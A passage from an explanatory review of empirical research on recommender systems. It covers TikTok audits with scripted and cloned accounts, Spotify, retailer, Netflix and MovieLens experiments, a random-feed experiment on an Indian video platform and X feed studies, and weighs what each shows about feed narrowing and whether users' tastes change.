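| Fitness | 76 | 3 |
| Sports betting | 89 | 3 |

Betting videos therefore went from almost none of the feed to nearly half within one long sitting. Real users would probably see a weaker effect, because few start with 25 videos on one subject and then skip everything else. The researchers counted only videos on the chosen topic, so the figures do not show how varied the rest of the feed was.

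Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAct*, tried to make test accounts behave more like people. They recorded two people watching 1,719 short videos and had a language model interview them about their habits. They then trained a model to predict from a video's images and sound how long each person would watch it. They let this model control new accounts on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, and counted the distinct categories in each run of 50 recommended videos. After 800 interactions, the count had fallen by 20 per cent for the account imitating one person and by 40 per cent for the account imitating the other.

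This is direct evidence that exposure narrowed on those accounts, but it is unclear how much of the fall their behaviour caused. Zhao and colleagues describe no comparison account that watched videos at random. Recommenders, including TikTok's, often start new users on a broad mix of popular videos, so some narrowing happens simply because personalisation has begun. A year-old account might show a much smaller fall.

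The imitation was also rough. For persona A, the predicted watch time was off by 5.1 seconds on average, although that user's median watch lasted only 5 seconds. For persona B, the average error was 19.08 seconds, almost the same as the 19.09 seconds for a language model with no special training. Training did reduce the errors for both users when Zhao and colleagues measured them relative to watch time. Two personas are too few to show whether 20 and 40 per cent are typical.

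### Skipping and "Not Interested"

A narrow feed matters less if users can easily change it. To test whether they can, the TikTok researchers cloned accounts by recording the data that the app sent to TikTok about one account's viewing and replaying it from new accounts. In a check with cooking videos, the feeds of four clones were statistically indistinguishable from the original's. This method lets researchers give accounts the same viewing history and vary only what they do next.

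In an initial test, clones of a cooking account each went through another 200 videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16 per cent for clones that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for clones that marked each one "Not Interested". This last figure did not differ significantly from the share in the feed of an account with no history.

The researchers then ran 15 experiments, five for each topic. Both methods reduced the number of unwanted videos. "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in 10 of the experiments, with no significant difference in the other five. So the button works, at least for an account that uses it every time. The researchers note that a real reduction can still be smaller than people expect, which may explain the user complaints mentioned earlier. The button is also hard to find, since users have to open the share menu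 or press and hold the video.

The effect did not always last. After rejecting a topic for 200 videos, some accounts began watching it again while matched accounts kept rejecting it. The researchers counted a relapse if an account that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its match.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
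| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A relapse is not always a failure of the recommender. If Ana tires of baking videos for a month and then starts watching them again, she may be glad to see more. But someone trying to give up gambling may watch a betting video in a weak moment and not want that one view to outweigh their earlier rejections. The experiment does not show whether a single lapse would have this effect, because the accounts that resumed watching a topic went back to watching every video on it.

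Zhao and colleagues tested a larger change of behaviour. After 400 videos, they reversed the accounts' habits for another 400, so that the accounts watched for a long time what the persona would have skipped and skipped what it would have watched. They then compared the mix of categories in the two periods on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

| Platform | Persona A | Persona B |
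|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app | 0.29 | 0.11 |

On Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5 to 6.25 per cent of persona A's feed, and music performances, which had not been among the ten largest categories, rose to 9.75 per cent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that users can escape more easily on Bilibili and that Douyin resisted persona B's change the most. The feeds clearly responded, but the size of the response is hard to judge because no account kept the same habits for all 800 videos to show how much the mix would have changed anyway.

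### Whether the findings last

Platforms often change their recommenders, and the videos available change every day. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues, 2025) tested how well earlier findings hold up by repeating two audits, one by Boeker and Urman (2022) and one by Vombatkere and colleagues (2024). The work took about nine person-months. One earlier team had published incomplete code, and the other's code was no longer available. Neither had described every detail that mattered, such as how long the accounts watched each video.

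Mosnar and colleagues ran their own version in early 2025 and found that watching videos now influenced the feed most, whereas the earlier audits had found that following a creator did. Boeker and Urman had found that watching more than 75 per cent of a video made little further difference, but in the new audit, accounts had to watch videos four times over to produce a strong effect. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were only about 10 per cent similar, measured by hashtags, compared with 35 per cent in the earlier audit. An audit that compares just two accounts could therefore mistake ordinary variation for personalisation.

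These differences do not prove that TikTok changed its recommender. Mosnar and colleagues used EU data protection law to request the data TikTok held on their accounts. The viewing history was almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. They found the same gap in the data of ordinary users who used only the website. If TikTok did not register those actions, the new audit could not measure their influence, and following would have seemed unimportant whether or not it was. TikTok also banned five of the accounts during the audit and 15 afterwards.

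The effect of location also looked large or moderate for the same videos, depending on how similarity was measured. When Mosnar and colleagues used a strict measure of shared hashtags, accounts in different countries were roughly a tenth as similar as accounts within the United States. A looser measure, which counted two videos as alike if any of their hashtags matched, put similarity at about 65 per cent between countries and 80 to 90 per cent within the United States.

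Earlier estimates of how many TikTok videos match a user's interests held up reasonably well. Vombatkere and colleagues had found that 30 to 50 per cent of videos matched, and Mosnar and colleagues found about 36 per cent for accounts with interests defined by hashtags. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, the figure for interested accounts was between 38 and 45 per cent. The three studies defined interests differently, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence, but it makes it more likely that a third to a half of TikTok's feed can reflect what an account has watched.

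*When 'For You' Isn't For You* also avoids some of the problems that Mosnar and colleagues found. The researchers used accounts on the mobile app, ran each experiment five times, and compared accounts running at the same time, so a change in what was popular would affect all of them. The finding that "Not Interested" usually works better than skipping is therefore more reliable than any exact percentage. The results still describe TikTok at one point in time, as the researchers acknowledge.

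### Why a scripted account cannot measure taste

Researchers can measure exposure well with a test account, because they can record every video the platform shows it. The account's consumption is much less informative, because the researchers script it. If they program the account to finish every cooking video, its viewing will narrow whenever its feed does.

The account has no tastes for the videos to change, so after 89 cooking videos it would respond to a page with cooking, football and choral music exactly as it did on the first day. The agents that Zhao and colleagues trained are more flexible, since they can respond to videos they have never encountered. But they learned to reproduce how two people watched in the past, and nothing in their design represents how those people's interests might change after 800 more videos.

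This also limits what test accounts can show about long-run exposure. If Ana grew bored with baking, she would start skipping the videos and her feed would become more varied, so a script that kept watching them would overstate how narrow her feed becomes. If the videos made her fonder of baking, she would watch more of them, and the script would understate the narrowing. Test accounts measure how the platform responds to a fixed pattern of behaviour, but not how the feed changes the user's behaviour.

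Logs that real users donate to researchers record both what the recommender showed and how the users responded, but the researchers cannot control either. Mosnar and colleagues cite a study by Zannettou and colleagues (2024) that collected TikTok histories this way. Participants in that study did not finish most videos, and they liked more of the recommended videos over time. The recommender may have become better at finding what they already enjoyed, or they may have come to enjoy what it showed them.

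## Experiments on the variety people consume

A randomised experiment avoids the selection problem of log studies because the platform assigns each person a recommender at random. Large groups formed this way start with nearly the same habits, so the recommender is the likely cause of any later difference in variety.

The meaning of the difference between groups still depends on what the comparison group saw. In a Spotify experiment, that group saw popular podcasts. On a retailer's website it saw no recommendations, and on Netflix it saw personalised recommendations from an older version of the system. Much of the apparent disagreement between these experiments comes from their different comparisons.

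### Personalised or popular podcasts

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of recommending podcasts to 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries, none of whom had ever played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, the app's home page offered each of them a shelf of ten podcasts. One group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. The other group saw podcasts that a neural network predicted each person would follow, based on their music listening and demographic details.

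Personalisation raised the number of podcast streams per user by 28.90 per cent. It also raised the share of people who played at least one podcast from 4.8 to 6.5 per cent, though most people ignored the podcast shelf whether or not it was personalised.

Among Spotify users who played a podcast, individual diversity was 11.51 per cent lower in the group given personalised recommendations than in the group given popular ones. Holtz and colleagues measured diversity as the entropy of each person's listening across Spotify's 13 podcast categories, using natural logarithms. The average was 0.55 with personalised recommendations and 0.62 with popular ones, equivalent to listening evenly across about 1.7 and 1.9 categories respectively.

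Across all users, however, average entropy was 21.16 per cent higher in the personalised group. A user who plays no podcasts has an entropy of zero, and personalisation led more of these users to start listening.

The 11.51 per cent figure has a selection problem of its own, because it compares only people who chose to listen. Personalisation may have attracted extra listeners with narrow interests, which would lower the average even if nobody's listening changed. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either system, and found a similar fall of 11.29 per cent. But they identified those people only from age, gender and account age, which predicted very little about who listened, so the adjustment could hardly have changed the result.

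The category labels may also distort the measure of variety. Podcast creators choose the labels, and the study divides each stream equally among a podcast's categories. A person who plays a single podcast with two labels therefore has an entropy of 0.69, more than the average listener in either group. The published averages imply only about 1.5 or 1.6 streams per listener, so much of the measured variety probably came from labels on single podcasts. If popular podcasts carry more labels than the ones the neural network chose, part of the difference between the groups comes from the labels rather than from how widely people listened. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how large that part is.

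Personalised recommendations spread listening more evenly across the 1,000 most played podcasts, with a Gini coefficient of streams of 0.642, compared with 0.692 for popular recommendations. Listeners in the personalised group were also less alike. A measure of how far each person's mix of categories lay from their group's average mix was 5.96 per cent higher in that group.

### Listening outside the shelf

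The experiment changed only the shelf on the home page, but personalisation also affected listening that began elsewhere in the app, such as in search or the user's library. It increased streams from the home page by 55.75 per cent and streams from elsewhere by 10.47 per cent. Entropy, measured for each place among the people who listened from it, was 17.70 per cent lower for home-page streams and 3.31 per cent lower for the others.

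Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations can change what people look for on their own, and perhaps their preferences. At least some of it has a simpler explanation. The shelf disappeared as soon as a user had played or followed any podcast. If Ana found a true-crime series there and searched for the next episode a day later, the second stream would count as coming from outside the home page, even though the shelf had led her to the series.

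Holtz and colleagues also cite an experiment on a news website by Claussen and colleagues (2019), in which personalisation reduced the variety of news each person read, and the effect spread to sections that were not personalised. The spillover on Spotify may therefore not be unique to its podcast shelf.

The effects on Spotify shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared, which suggests that two weeks of recommendations did not create a lasting habit. But the podcast shelf was briefly missing from the app after the experiment, and in late May Spotify launched the personalised version for everybody. Both groups then had the same recommender, so some of the later convergence was to be expected.

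The experiment also provides little evidence about the feedback loop. Spotify chose each person's ten podcasts in advance and did not update the selection based on what they played, so any narrowing came from a single round of personalisation.

### Recommendations or none

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analysed a two-week experiment with 1,138,238 people and 82,290 products on the Canadian website of a large retailer. Most visitors saw no recommendations. Two smaller groups saw a panel on each product page listing other products viewed or bought by people who had viewed or bought that one. This method, called collaborative filtering, relies on what customers do rather than on product descriptions.

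Both panels lowered aggregate diversity, meaning that total purchases became more concentrated on a few types of product. The effect was larger for the panel based on purchases. Compared with no recommendations, that panel raised the best-selling subcategory's share of sales from 2.2 to 5.6 per cent and the top five's share from 10.0 to 14.5 per cent.

Lee and Hosanagar found no matching fall in individual diversity. When they examined 16 product categories separately, most differences were not statistically significant, and the rest included both increases and decreases. Among people who viewed or bought films, individual diversity rose while aggregate diversity fell. Customers who saw the purchase-based panel bought films from more genres, but many of them added the same genre, comedy.

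Lee and Hosanagar explain this as correlated exploration. The panel leads customers to products they would not otherwise have tried, but it leads similar customers to the same ones. Many of the simulations produced the same pattern.

The individual result is weak evidence that recommendations leave personal variety intact. Only 16,774 people bought anything, and most of them bought a single item, so there was almost no variety to measure. Lee and Hosanagar also calculated each person's Gini coefficient over every subcategory, including those where the person bought nothing, and the average was about 0.998 in every group, close to the maximum of 1. The experiment could have missed a real change in how widely people shopped, and a longer one would have been a better test.

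The purchase-based panel raised the number of items per buyer by 5 per cent, from 2.44 to 2.56. Sales of niche products increased, but sales of popular ones increased more, so niche products lost market share. A seller of niche products could therefore earn more even though the recommender made the market as a whole more concentrated.

The retailer retrained its recommender every three days, so the experiment included some of the feedback loop. However, the training data came from the entire website, and about 77 per cent of the people in the study saw no recommendations. Their independent choices probably limited how far the system could reinforce its own suggestions. If every customer had seen the panels for a year, the concentration might have been greater.

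### Why the two experiments disagree

Personalised recommendations raised aggregate diversity on Spotify and lowered it at the retailer. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the algorithm, the setting and the measure of diversity may all have contributed to the difference. The measure is unlikely to explain it, because consumption on Spotify was also less concentrated when measured by the Gini coefficient, which Lee and Hosanagar used.

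The choice of comparison better explains why experiments disagree. Suppose the Gini coefficient of all plays on a service is 0.5 without recommendations, 0.6 with personalised ones and 0.7 when everybody sees a list of hits. Experiments on the same personalised system would correctly find that it concentrates consumption when compared with no recommendations, and that it spreads consumption out when compared with the list of hits.

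The comparison group also matters for individual diversity, because a list of hits usually mixes more genres than one person would choose. Every group in the Spotify experiment had a podcast shelf, so the experiment can't show whether personalised recommendations made listening narrower than it would have been without a shelf.

An experiment could test this explanation if it included all three conditions and participants consumed enough during it to measure each person's variety.

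### An updated recommender against a frozen one

Companies that already personalise everything seldom switch their recommenders off. They can instead use a holdback, in which a small group of users keeps an old version of the system while everyone else receives the updates. This measures the combined effect of all the updates, whereas a normal test measures one at a time.

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, report a 60-day holdback experiment with 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers, run from February to April 2025. The control group kept the existing recommender. The other group received every improvement Netflix released during the test, including changes to the model's design, its input data and the weight it gave to actions such as plays and ratings. According to the paper, none of these changes was designed to favour titles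 of a particular popularity.

The researchers divided titles into the most popular 5 per cent, the next 45 per cent and the least popular half. The updates moved recommendations and plays from the most popular titles to the middle group, with little change for the least popular half.

They also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the titles' shares. If four titles each have a quarter of plays, the index is 0.25. If one title has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, it is 0.52. The updated recommender lowered the index by 5.7 per cent for recommendations but only 1.2 per cent for plays. Plays may have changed less because people also search for titles and continue series they have already started.

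Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a model in which a recommender shows hits when its predictions are uncertain. For example, out of 100 viewers, 60 might most enjoy a hit, 30 a moderately popular film and 10 an obscure one. An older system identifies 12 of the 30 who prefer the moderately popular film and 1 of the 10 who prefer the obscure one, and shows the hit to the other 87 viewers. A better system identifies 18 and 2, so it shows the hit to 80. The moderately popular film gains most because it has enough viewers to learn from and many potential fans whom the old system missed, while the obscure film has too few of both. If this is right, better algorithms can reduce popularity bias without anyone aiming for variety, at least on a service with as much data as Netflix.

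The experiment provides much less evidence about the variety of each subscriber's viewing. The number of different titles each subscriber played rose by 1.2 per cent, compared with 0.62 per cent for total plays and 0.37 per cent for viewing hours. But the study does not report how varied those titles were. A subscriber who played eleven crime dramas instead of ten would add to the increase without watching a wider range of genres.

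The gains in engagement are small, partly because the test covers only two months of updates to a system that Netflix had been improving for about twenty years. They are also unsurprising, since Netflix had tested each change individually to confirm that it was an improvement. The fall in concentration is more informative because the updates did not target it. All the researchers worked at Netflix during the project, and the company benefits from evidence that the system recommends more than the biggest hits.

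Both groups had a highly personalised homepage throughout, so the experiment shows that consumption became less concentrated as the recommender improved, but not whether it is more or less concentrated than it would be without one.

### Estimates for recommenders that Netflix no longer uses

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with a much simpler one. They fitted a statistical model of viewing choices to data from two million users in the United States and about 7,000 titles, then used it to calculate what people would watch under other systems. They did not test the replacement experimentally.

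| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement | Change in consumption diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, used about ten years earlier | −4% | Large fall |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | Large fall |
| Random titles | −16% | Minimal increase |

The current system produces more engagement and more diversity than the two older methods. Compared with random titles, it produces much more engagement and only slightly less diversity. The two months of updates tested in the Netflix holdback raised the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21 per cent, about a twentieth of the current system's estimated gain over matrix factorisation.

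The model assumes that, after accounting for the information the recommender had about a user and a title, the remaining differences in what people saw were effectively random. If the recommender used a sign of interest that the model doesn't include, the model will count part of that interest as an effect of the recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix randomly showed people more or less of certain categories. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened.

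That check supports the model's predictions for modest changes to the homepage. Replacing the entire recommender is a much larger change, and people might respond by searching more or cancelling. Five of the six researchers worked at Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

### Showing an item and informing the user

A recommendation brings an item to someone's attention and suggests that she will like it. If attention is enough to get people to try something, a platform could broaden what they consume by putting unfamiliar items in the feed. But many people will scroll past those items if they also need a reason to expect to enjoy them.

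Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated the two effects on MovieLens, the film recommendation site used in one of the log studies. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films that the site predicted the user would like most and sorted them into sets of three with similar predictions. In each set, they randomly assigned one film to be eligible for recommendation, one to be shown without a recommendation and one to a control group.

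To show a film without recommending it, the researchers included it in a survey. Users saw the film's title and poster, but not the site's predicted rating, and said how much they expected to like it. The survey also included films from the recommendation group, and only those could appear among the "top picks" on the home page, with a predicted rating. The main analysis followed 1,006 users for up to about six months.

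The stricter measure of viewing used the dates on which people said they had watched a film. On this measure, users watched 1.2 per cent of the control films. Being in the survey group added 0.2 percentage points, and being in the recommendation group added a further 1.8, for a total of 3.2 per cent. A looser measure, based on when users rated films, gave additions of 1.1 and 1.3 points. On both measures, recommending a film had an effect beyond showing it, but the size of that effect depended on the measure used.

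Attention may still account for some of that gap. A film among the top picks could stay on the user's home page, where they could click on it for details, until they completed another survey. A poster in a survey gives a film much less exposure than a place in a feed.

There is nevertheless evidence that information played a part. Users were more likely to watch films they expected to enjoy and felt sure about. Recommendations did not make users more certain on average, but they reduced uncertainty about the films users had been least sure of. Recommending a film also raised the chance that a user would open its details page, from 1.2 per cent to 5.7 per cent in one comparison, whereas including it in the survey had no such effect.

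Zielnicki and colleagues found a compatible result for Netflix. They compared how likely a user is to watch a title recommended to her with how likely an average user is to watch it if she is not shown it. About 51 per cent of the difference arose because the system picked people who were already more likely to watch. Another 42 per cent came from the extra influence that recommendations had on those people, and only 7 per cent from the effect that showing the title would have on anyone.

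These results suggest that filling a feed with unrelated items would broaden what people see much more than what they consume. A recommender might broaden consumption more by giving people good reasons to try something unfamiliar.

The MovieLens experiment also supports an assumption in the earlier model of 200 items in a circle, where users tended to stay close to what they had tried. People held similar beliefs about similar films, and watching one film made them more certain about others like it. A recommendation alone did not have this wider effect. If someone watches a recommended thriller, other thrillers may seem a safer choice than a musical, even without further recommendations. That feedback loop would work through what the user has learned, though Aridor and colleagues did not measure whether people's viewing became narrower.

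### Letting users choose how varied the list is

A platform could let its users choose how much variety they get. Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) first interviewed 17 active MovieLens users for *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*. Twelve of the 16 who answered felt that the site had at some point recommended films too similar to those they had already seen. But six of the ten who expressed a clear attitude towards this were neutral, and several users found narrow recommendations useful when they wanted something specific.

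The researchers then tested two additions to the home page. One was a row of "Broad Recommendations", which was still personalised but more varied than the usual top picks. The other was a slider with five levels of diversity, which reset to the middle level at each login. They tested each addition with people who had rated a wide range of films and with people who had rated a narrow range.

Sun and colleagues report that access to broader recommendations improved engagement and general satisfaction, and gave users opportunities to move beyond their usual films. How much control people had and which interface they preferred predicted their satisfaction better than other factors, so a single level of variety is unlikely to suit everyone. MovieLens users are also unusual in that they visit a site specifically to look for films and take the time to rate them, whereas someone casually watching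 short videos might never use a slider.

### Does variety cost engagement?

Holtz and colleagues call their results an "engagement-diversity trade-off" because personalisation increased streams but reduced the variety of each listener's podcasts. The trade-off applies only to individual diversity, since aggregate diversity rose along with engagement on Spotify, as it did in the Netflix holdback.

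Holtz and colleagues estimate that people who would have listened to podcasts under either system played slightly fewer with personalised recommendations, by 0.082 streams per person. The entire increase in streams came from people who would otherwise have played none. If these estimates are right, existing listeners got less variety without listening more, while new listeners gained some variety because they had started with none. A platform could in principle use personalised recommendations to attract new listeners, then offer them a broader selection.

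The balance could also change over a longer period if varied listening helps to keep subscribers. The analysis of Spotify logs did not establish whether it does, and none of the experiments in this section lasted long enough to test it.

The table compares the studies that report diversity results for different recommenders. The results are experimental, except those from Zielnicki and colleagues, which are model estimates.

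| Study | Comparison | Individual diversity | Aggregate diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues, Spotify | Personalised podcasts against popular ones, two weeks | 11.51% lower among listeners, 21.16% higher across all users | Higher: Gini of streams 0.642 against 0.692 |
| Lee and Hosanagar, retailer | Collaborative filtering against no recommendations, two weeks | No clear change overall, higher for films | Lower: top five subcategories had 14.5% of sales against 10.0% |
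| Aridor and colleagues, Netflix | Updated recommender against a frozen one, 60 days | 1.2% more distinct titles per user, variety of genres not reported | Higher: concentration of plays 1.2% lower |
| Zielnicki and colleagues, Netflix | Current recommender against popular titles or matrix factorisation | No separate estimate | Overall diversity much higher than with either alternative |

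## Experiments on whether tastes change or only the feed

The experiments on variety measured what people consumed while they were using a particular recommender. If a feed changes someone's taste, the effect should last after they stop using that feed. The Spotify podcast experiment gave only a hint of such a change, because listening also changed outside the shelf that the experiment altered.

A more direct test is to alter the feed of a randomly chosen group and see whether their behaviour changes, then restore the feed and see whether their behaviour changes back. Suppose Ana's video app fills a fifth of her feed with chess for a month. If she watches the chess videos but stops as soon as the app stops offering them, her taste probably hasn't changed.

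If she is still watching chess two months later, she may have come to like it. But she may also have followed three chess channels during the month, so the app keeps showing her their videos. Or the app's model may keep recommending chess because she watched earlier chess videos to the end. Researchers would have to undo more than the original change to tell these explanations apart. The table shows what would happen to her viewing if each explanation were the only true one.

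| What keeps Ana watching chess | Normal ranking returns | Her new follows are also removed | Her profile in the model is also reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts she followed | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| The model's updated profile of her | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Her taste | Continues | Continues | Continues if she can still find chess |

### A month of random posts

For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a platform she calls TipTop, an Indian service similar to TikTok that has about 200 million users. In February 2023, TipTop replaced the whole personalised feed with random recommendations for 2 million users, while 6 million others kept the normal feed. It replaced each treated user's profile with random numbers close to the average profile, so these users saw roughly a sample of an average user's feed.

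Kalra was mainly interested in toxic posts, especially attacks on India's Muslim minority. She identified them with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a comment is to make someone leave a discussion. Her main results cover one month and 231,814 Hindi-language users who had viewed at least 200 posts in the previous December.

| Average per user over the month | Normal feed | Random feed | Change |
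|---|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | 247 | 211 | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |
| Toxic shares per toxic post viewed | 0.040 | 0.047 | +18% |

Time on the platform also fell by 35 per cent, from about 7 hours to 4.5.

Users with the random feed saw 27 per cent fewer toxic posts, but the number they shared fell by less than that because they were more likely to share the ones they saw. Kalra takes this as a sign that their tastes stayed the same. For example, a man who likes to forward two angry political posts a week to a WhatsApp group might see ten a week with the normal feed and seven with the random one. If his taste hasn't changed, he still forwards two, so he shares a larger fraction of the ones he sees.

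A survey of more than 8,000 users supports the same conclusion. It found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups and was precise enough to rule out gaps of 5 percentage points or more.

Kalra also fitted a model in which the toxic proportion of what someone shares depends on the toxic proportion of her feed and on her own taste:

toxic proportion of shares = (toxic proportion of feed)^θ × (taste)^(1 − θ)

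In Kalra's model, θ measures how far people's sharing follows their feed rather than their own taste, from 0 (only taste matters) to 1 (only the feed matters). Kalra estimates θ at 0.16, so halving the toxic proportion of someone's feed would lower the toxic proportion of their shares by about 10 per cent. But the model assumes that taste is fixed, so it can't test whether taste changes.

### Stable taste or selective exit?

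The fifth of users who had seen the most toxic content before the experiment cut back the most, viewing 23 per cent fewer posts, while the fifth who had seen the least did not cut back. This could distort the sharing rate. If casual viewers of toxic posts left and habitual sharers stayed, the rate would rise even if nobody had become more likely to share a given post.

Kalra checked this by recalculating her results under extreme assumptions about who had left the platform. The results changed little because few people left altogether. But the check does not cover reduced use, and the heaviest viewers of toxic posts mostly kept logging in but spent less time on the platform. They may have stopped scrolling idly but still visited to look for something to forward.

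The figures for all posts count against that explanation, because less idle scrolling should have raised the sharing rate for every kind of post, but total shares per post viewed fell by about a quarter. The rate for toxic posts did rise, though the size of the rise is less certain. The 18 per cent appears to average each user's own ratio, which gives someone who saw two toxic posts as much weight as someone who saw fifty. Dividing average toxic shares by average toxic views gives a rise of only about 10 per cent. Users with the random feed also searched more, but posts found through search made up 0.004 per cent of shares, so searching can't explain the result.

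The users with the least toxic feeds provide a cleaner test because they did not reduce their viewing. The random feed raised the number of toxic posts they saw from 10 to 13 a month, but they did not share significantly more toxic posts. The average user shares a toxic post only about once every two months, however, so the experiment could have missed a small increase.

A month of different posts therefore seems to have had little effect on what people wanted to share. This is weaker evidence that exposure doesn't shape taste, because some users may have found posts like their usual ones elsewhere. In the survey, heavy viewers of toxic posts given the random feed reported spending more time on other video apps, although the result fell just short of statistical significance.

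The study is still a working paper, according to Kalra's CV. The abstract for her February talk, *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), reports the same 27 per cent fall. Like the abstract of *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, it attributes the fall mainly to people with a strong interest in toxic posts using the platform less. The full 2025 paper suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The users with the most toxic feeds viewed 23 per cent fewer posts but 49 per cent fewer toxic ones, so the proportion of toxic posts in their feeds must have fallen too.

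The design also differs from the plan Kalra registered in 2023 as *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media*, which was to assign whole neighbourhoods and villages, 4 million users in total. The paper reports assigning 8 million users individually.

The random feed lasted until the end of 2023, and Kalra collected data for three months afterwards. The paper reports survey answers from that period but not what people viewed or shared once personalisation returned, so it covers only the first step of the test.

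### One boosted video and eight weeks of effects

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, followed users for eight weeks after a much smaller change had ended. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to persuade people to go to bed, in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late. For a random tenth of users, the ranking system raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. Each of these users therefore received at most one boosted video, on a platform that serves the average user about 400 a day.

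The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During the campaign week, the treated group's late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher than the comparison group's, and its total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Total use remained 0.8 to 1.0 per cent higher for six more weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues describe these effects as unusually large for so small a change. Only 18 per cent of the treated group saw a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the other group. If the whole effect came from people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, one video of less than half a minute raised their late-night use that week by 93 per cent.

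Luo and colleagues think the video mattered because it changed the recommender's estimates of what people would watch. Suppose Ana's app estimates that she would watch a choir rehearsal for only 6 seconds, so it hardly ever shows her one. Because each update uses resources, the app changes her recommendations only if new data move that estimate by at least 3 seconds. An occasional choir clip moves it by 1 second, so her feed stays the same. Luo and colleagues call the range in which evidence is too weak to trigger an update the inaction zone. If a campaign then puts a rehearsal in her feed and she watches it twice, the estimate might jump to 12 seconds. The app would start recommending choir videos and continue after the campaign, even though Ana's taste for choirs had not changed.

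Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration because the campaign made the system collect data it would not have collected by itself. The idea fits recommenders that update in batches, like this one, better than those that update almost continuously, like Monolith.

### Did the model change, or the user?

The main evidence that the model changed is the mix of videos the platform recommended. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations that were games videos was 3.9 per cent larger in the treated group than in the comparison group. The share for anime was 2.5 per cent larger, and the share for books was 2.4 per cent smaller. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign. A model that had raised its estimate of people's interest in celebrities would plausibly produce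 this pattern.

However, the share of celebrity videos themselves was only 0.6 per cent larger, which is odd if the system had discovered unmet demand for them. Luo and colleagues also count each day of a person's use as a separate observation, although habits persist from day to day, so their results look more precise than they are. The increases in use during the campaign are large enough to remain statistically significant after a strict correction for this, but some of the changes in categories might not be.

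A change in the users could also have produced the new mix. If the campaign led people to stay up later for some other reason, and late-night viewers watch more games and anime, the treated group's recommendations would have shifted towards both. The platform also uses the time of day in scoring videos, which could add to the shift.

To separate the two explanations, Luo and colleagues looked at how many videos the system recommended in each category and what proportion of them people watched. That proportion rose in almost every category, whether or not the category was related to celebrities. They argue that if the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, the increase would have been concentrated in related categories. They attribute it instead to the system choosing better videos within each category. But the proportion would also have risen if people had become keener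 on the app in general.

They argue against that possibility by pointing out that the campaign had no effect on live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender doesn't control. They also expected the recommended share of celebrity videos to rise most among people who had previously seen a moderate number of them, because the system would have the most to learn about this group. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

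A changed model is therefore a plausible explanation, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out that users became more attached to the platform. They also don't examine in their main analysis whether users began to follow the celebrities they had seen. The platform could have tested whether the changed model sustained the effect by restoring the pre-campaign profiles of a random half of the treated users. An immediate fall in late-night use in that half only would have shown that it did.

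### Switching an algorithm on and off

On a network where people follow accounts, researchers can remove the ranking model from the feed by showing posts in chronological order. Academics working with Meta did this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election (Guess et al., 2023). They found that a chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

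One interpretation is that feed algorithms don't influence political opinion. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) considered another, that the algorithm might have had its effect when people first used it, by leading them to follow accounts they would still see in a chronological feed. Switching it off later would then change little. Kalra similarly criticises the Meta experiments because even a chronological feed depends on a network that people built according to their preferences.

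In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one containing only posts from accounts they followed. To test the effect of switching in either direction, Gauthier and colleagues paid active American users to keep to one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed before. The table compares people who were assigned to switch with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. Some effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants differed from one another.

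| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 standard deviations higher | 0.06 lower, not significant |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | 0.12 standard deviations higher | 0.02 higher, not significant |
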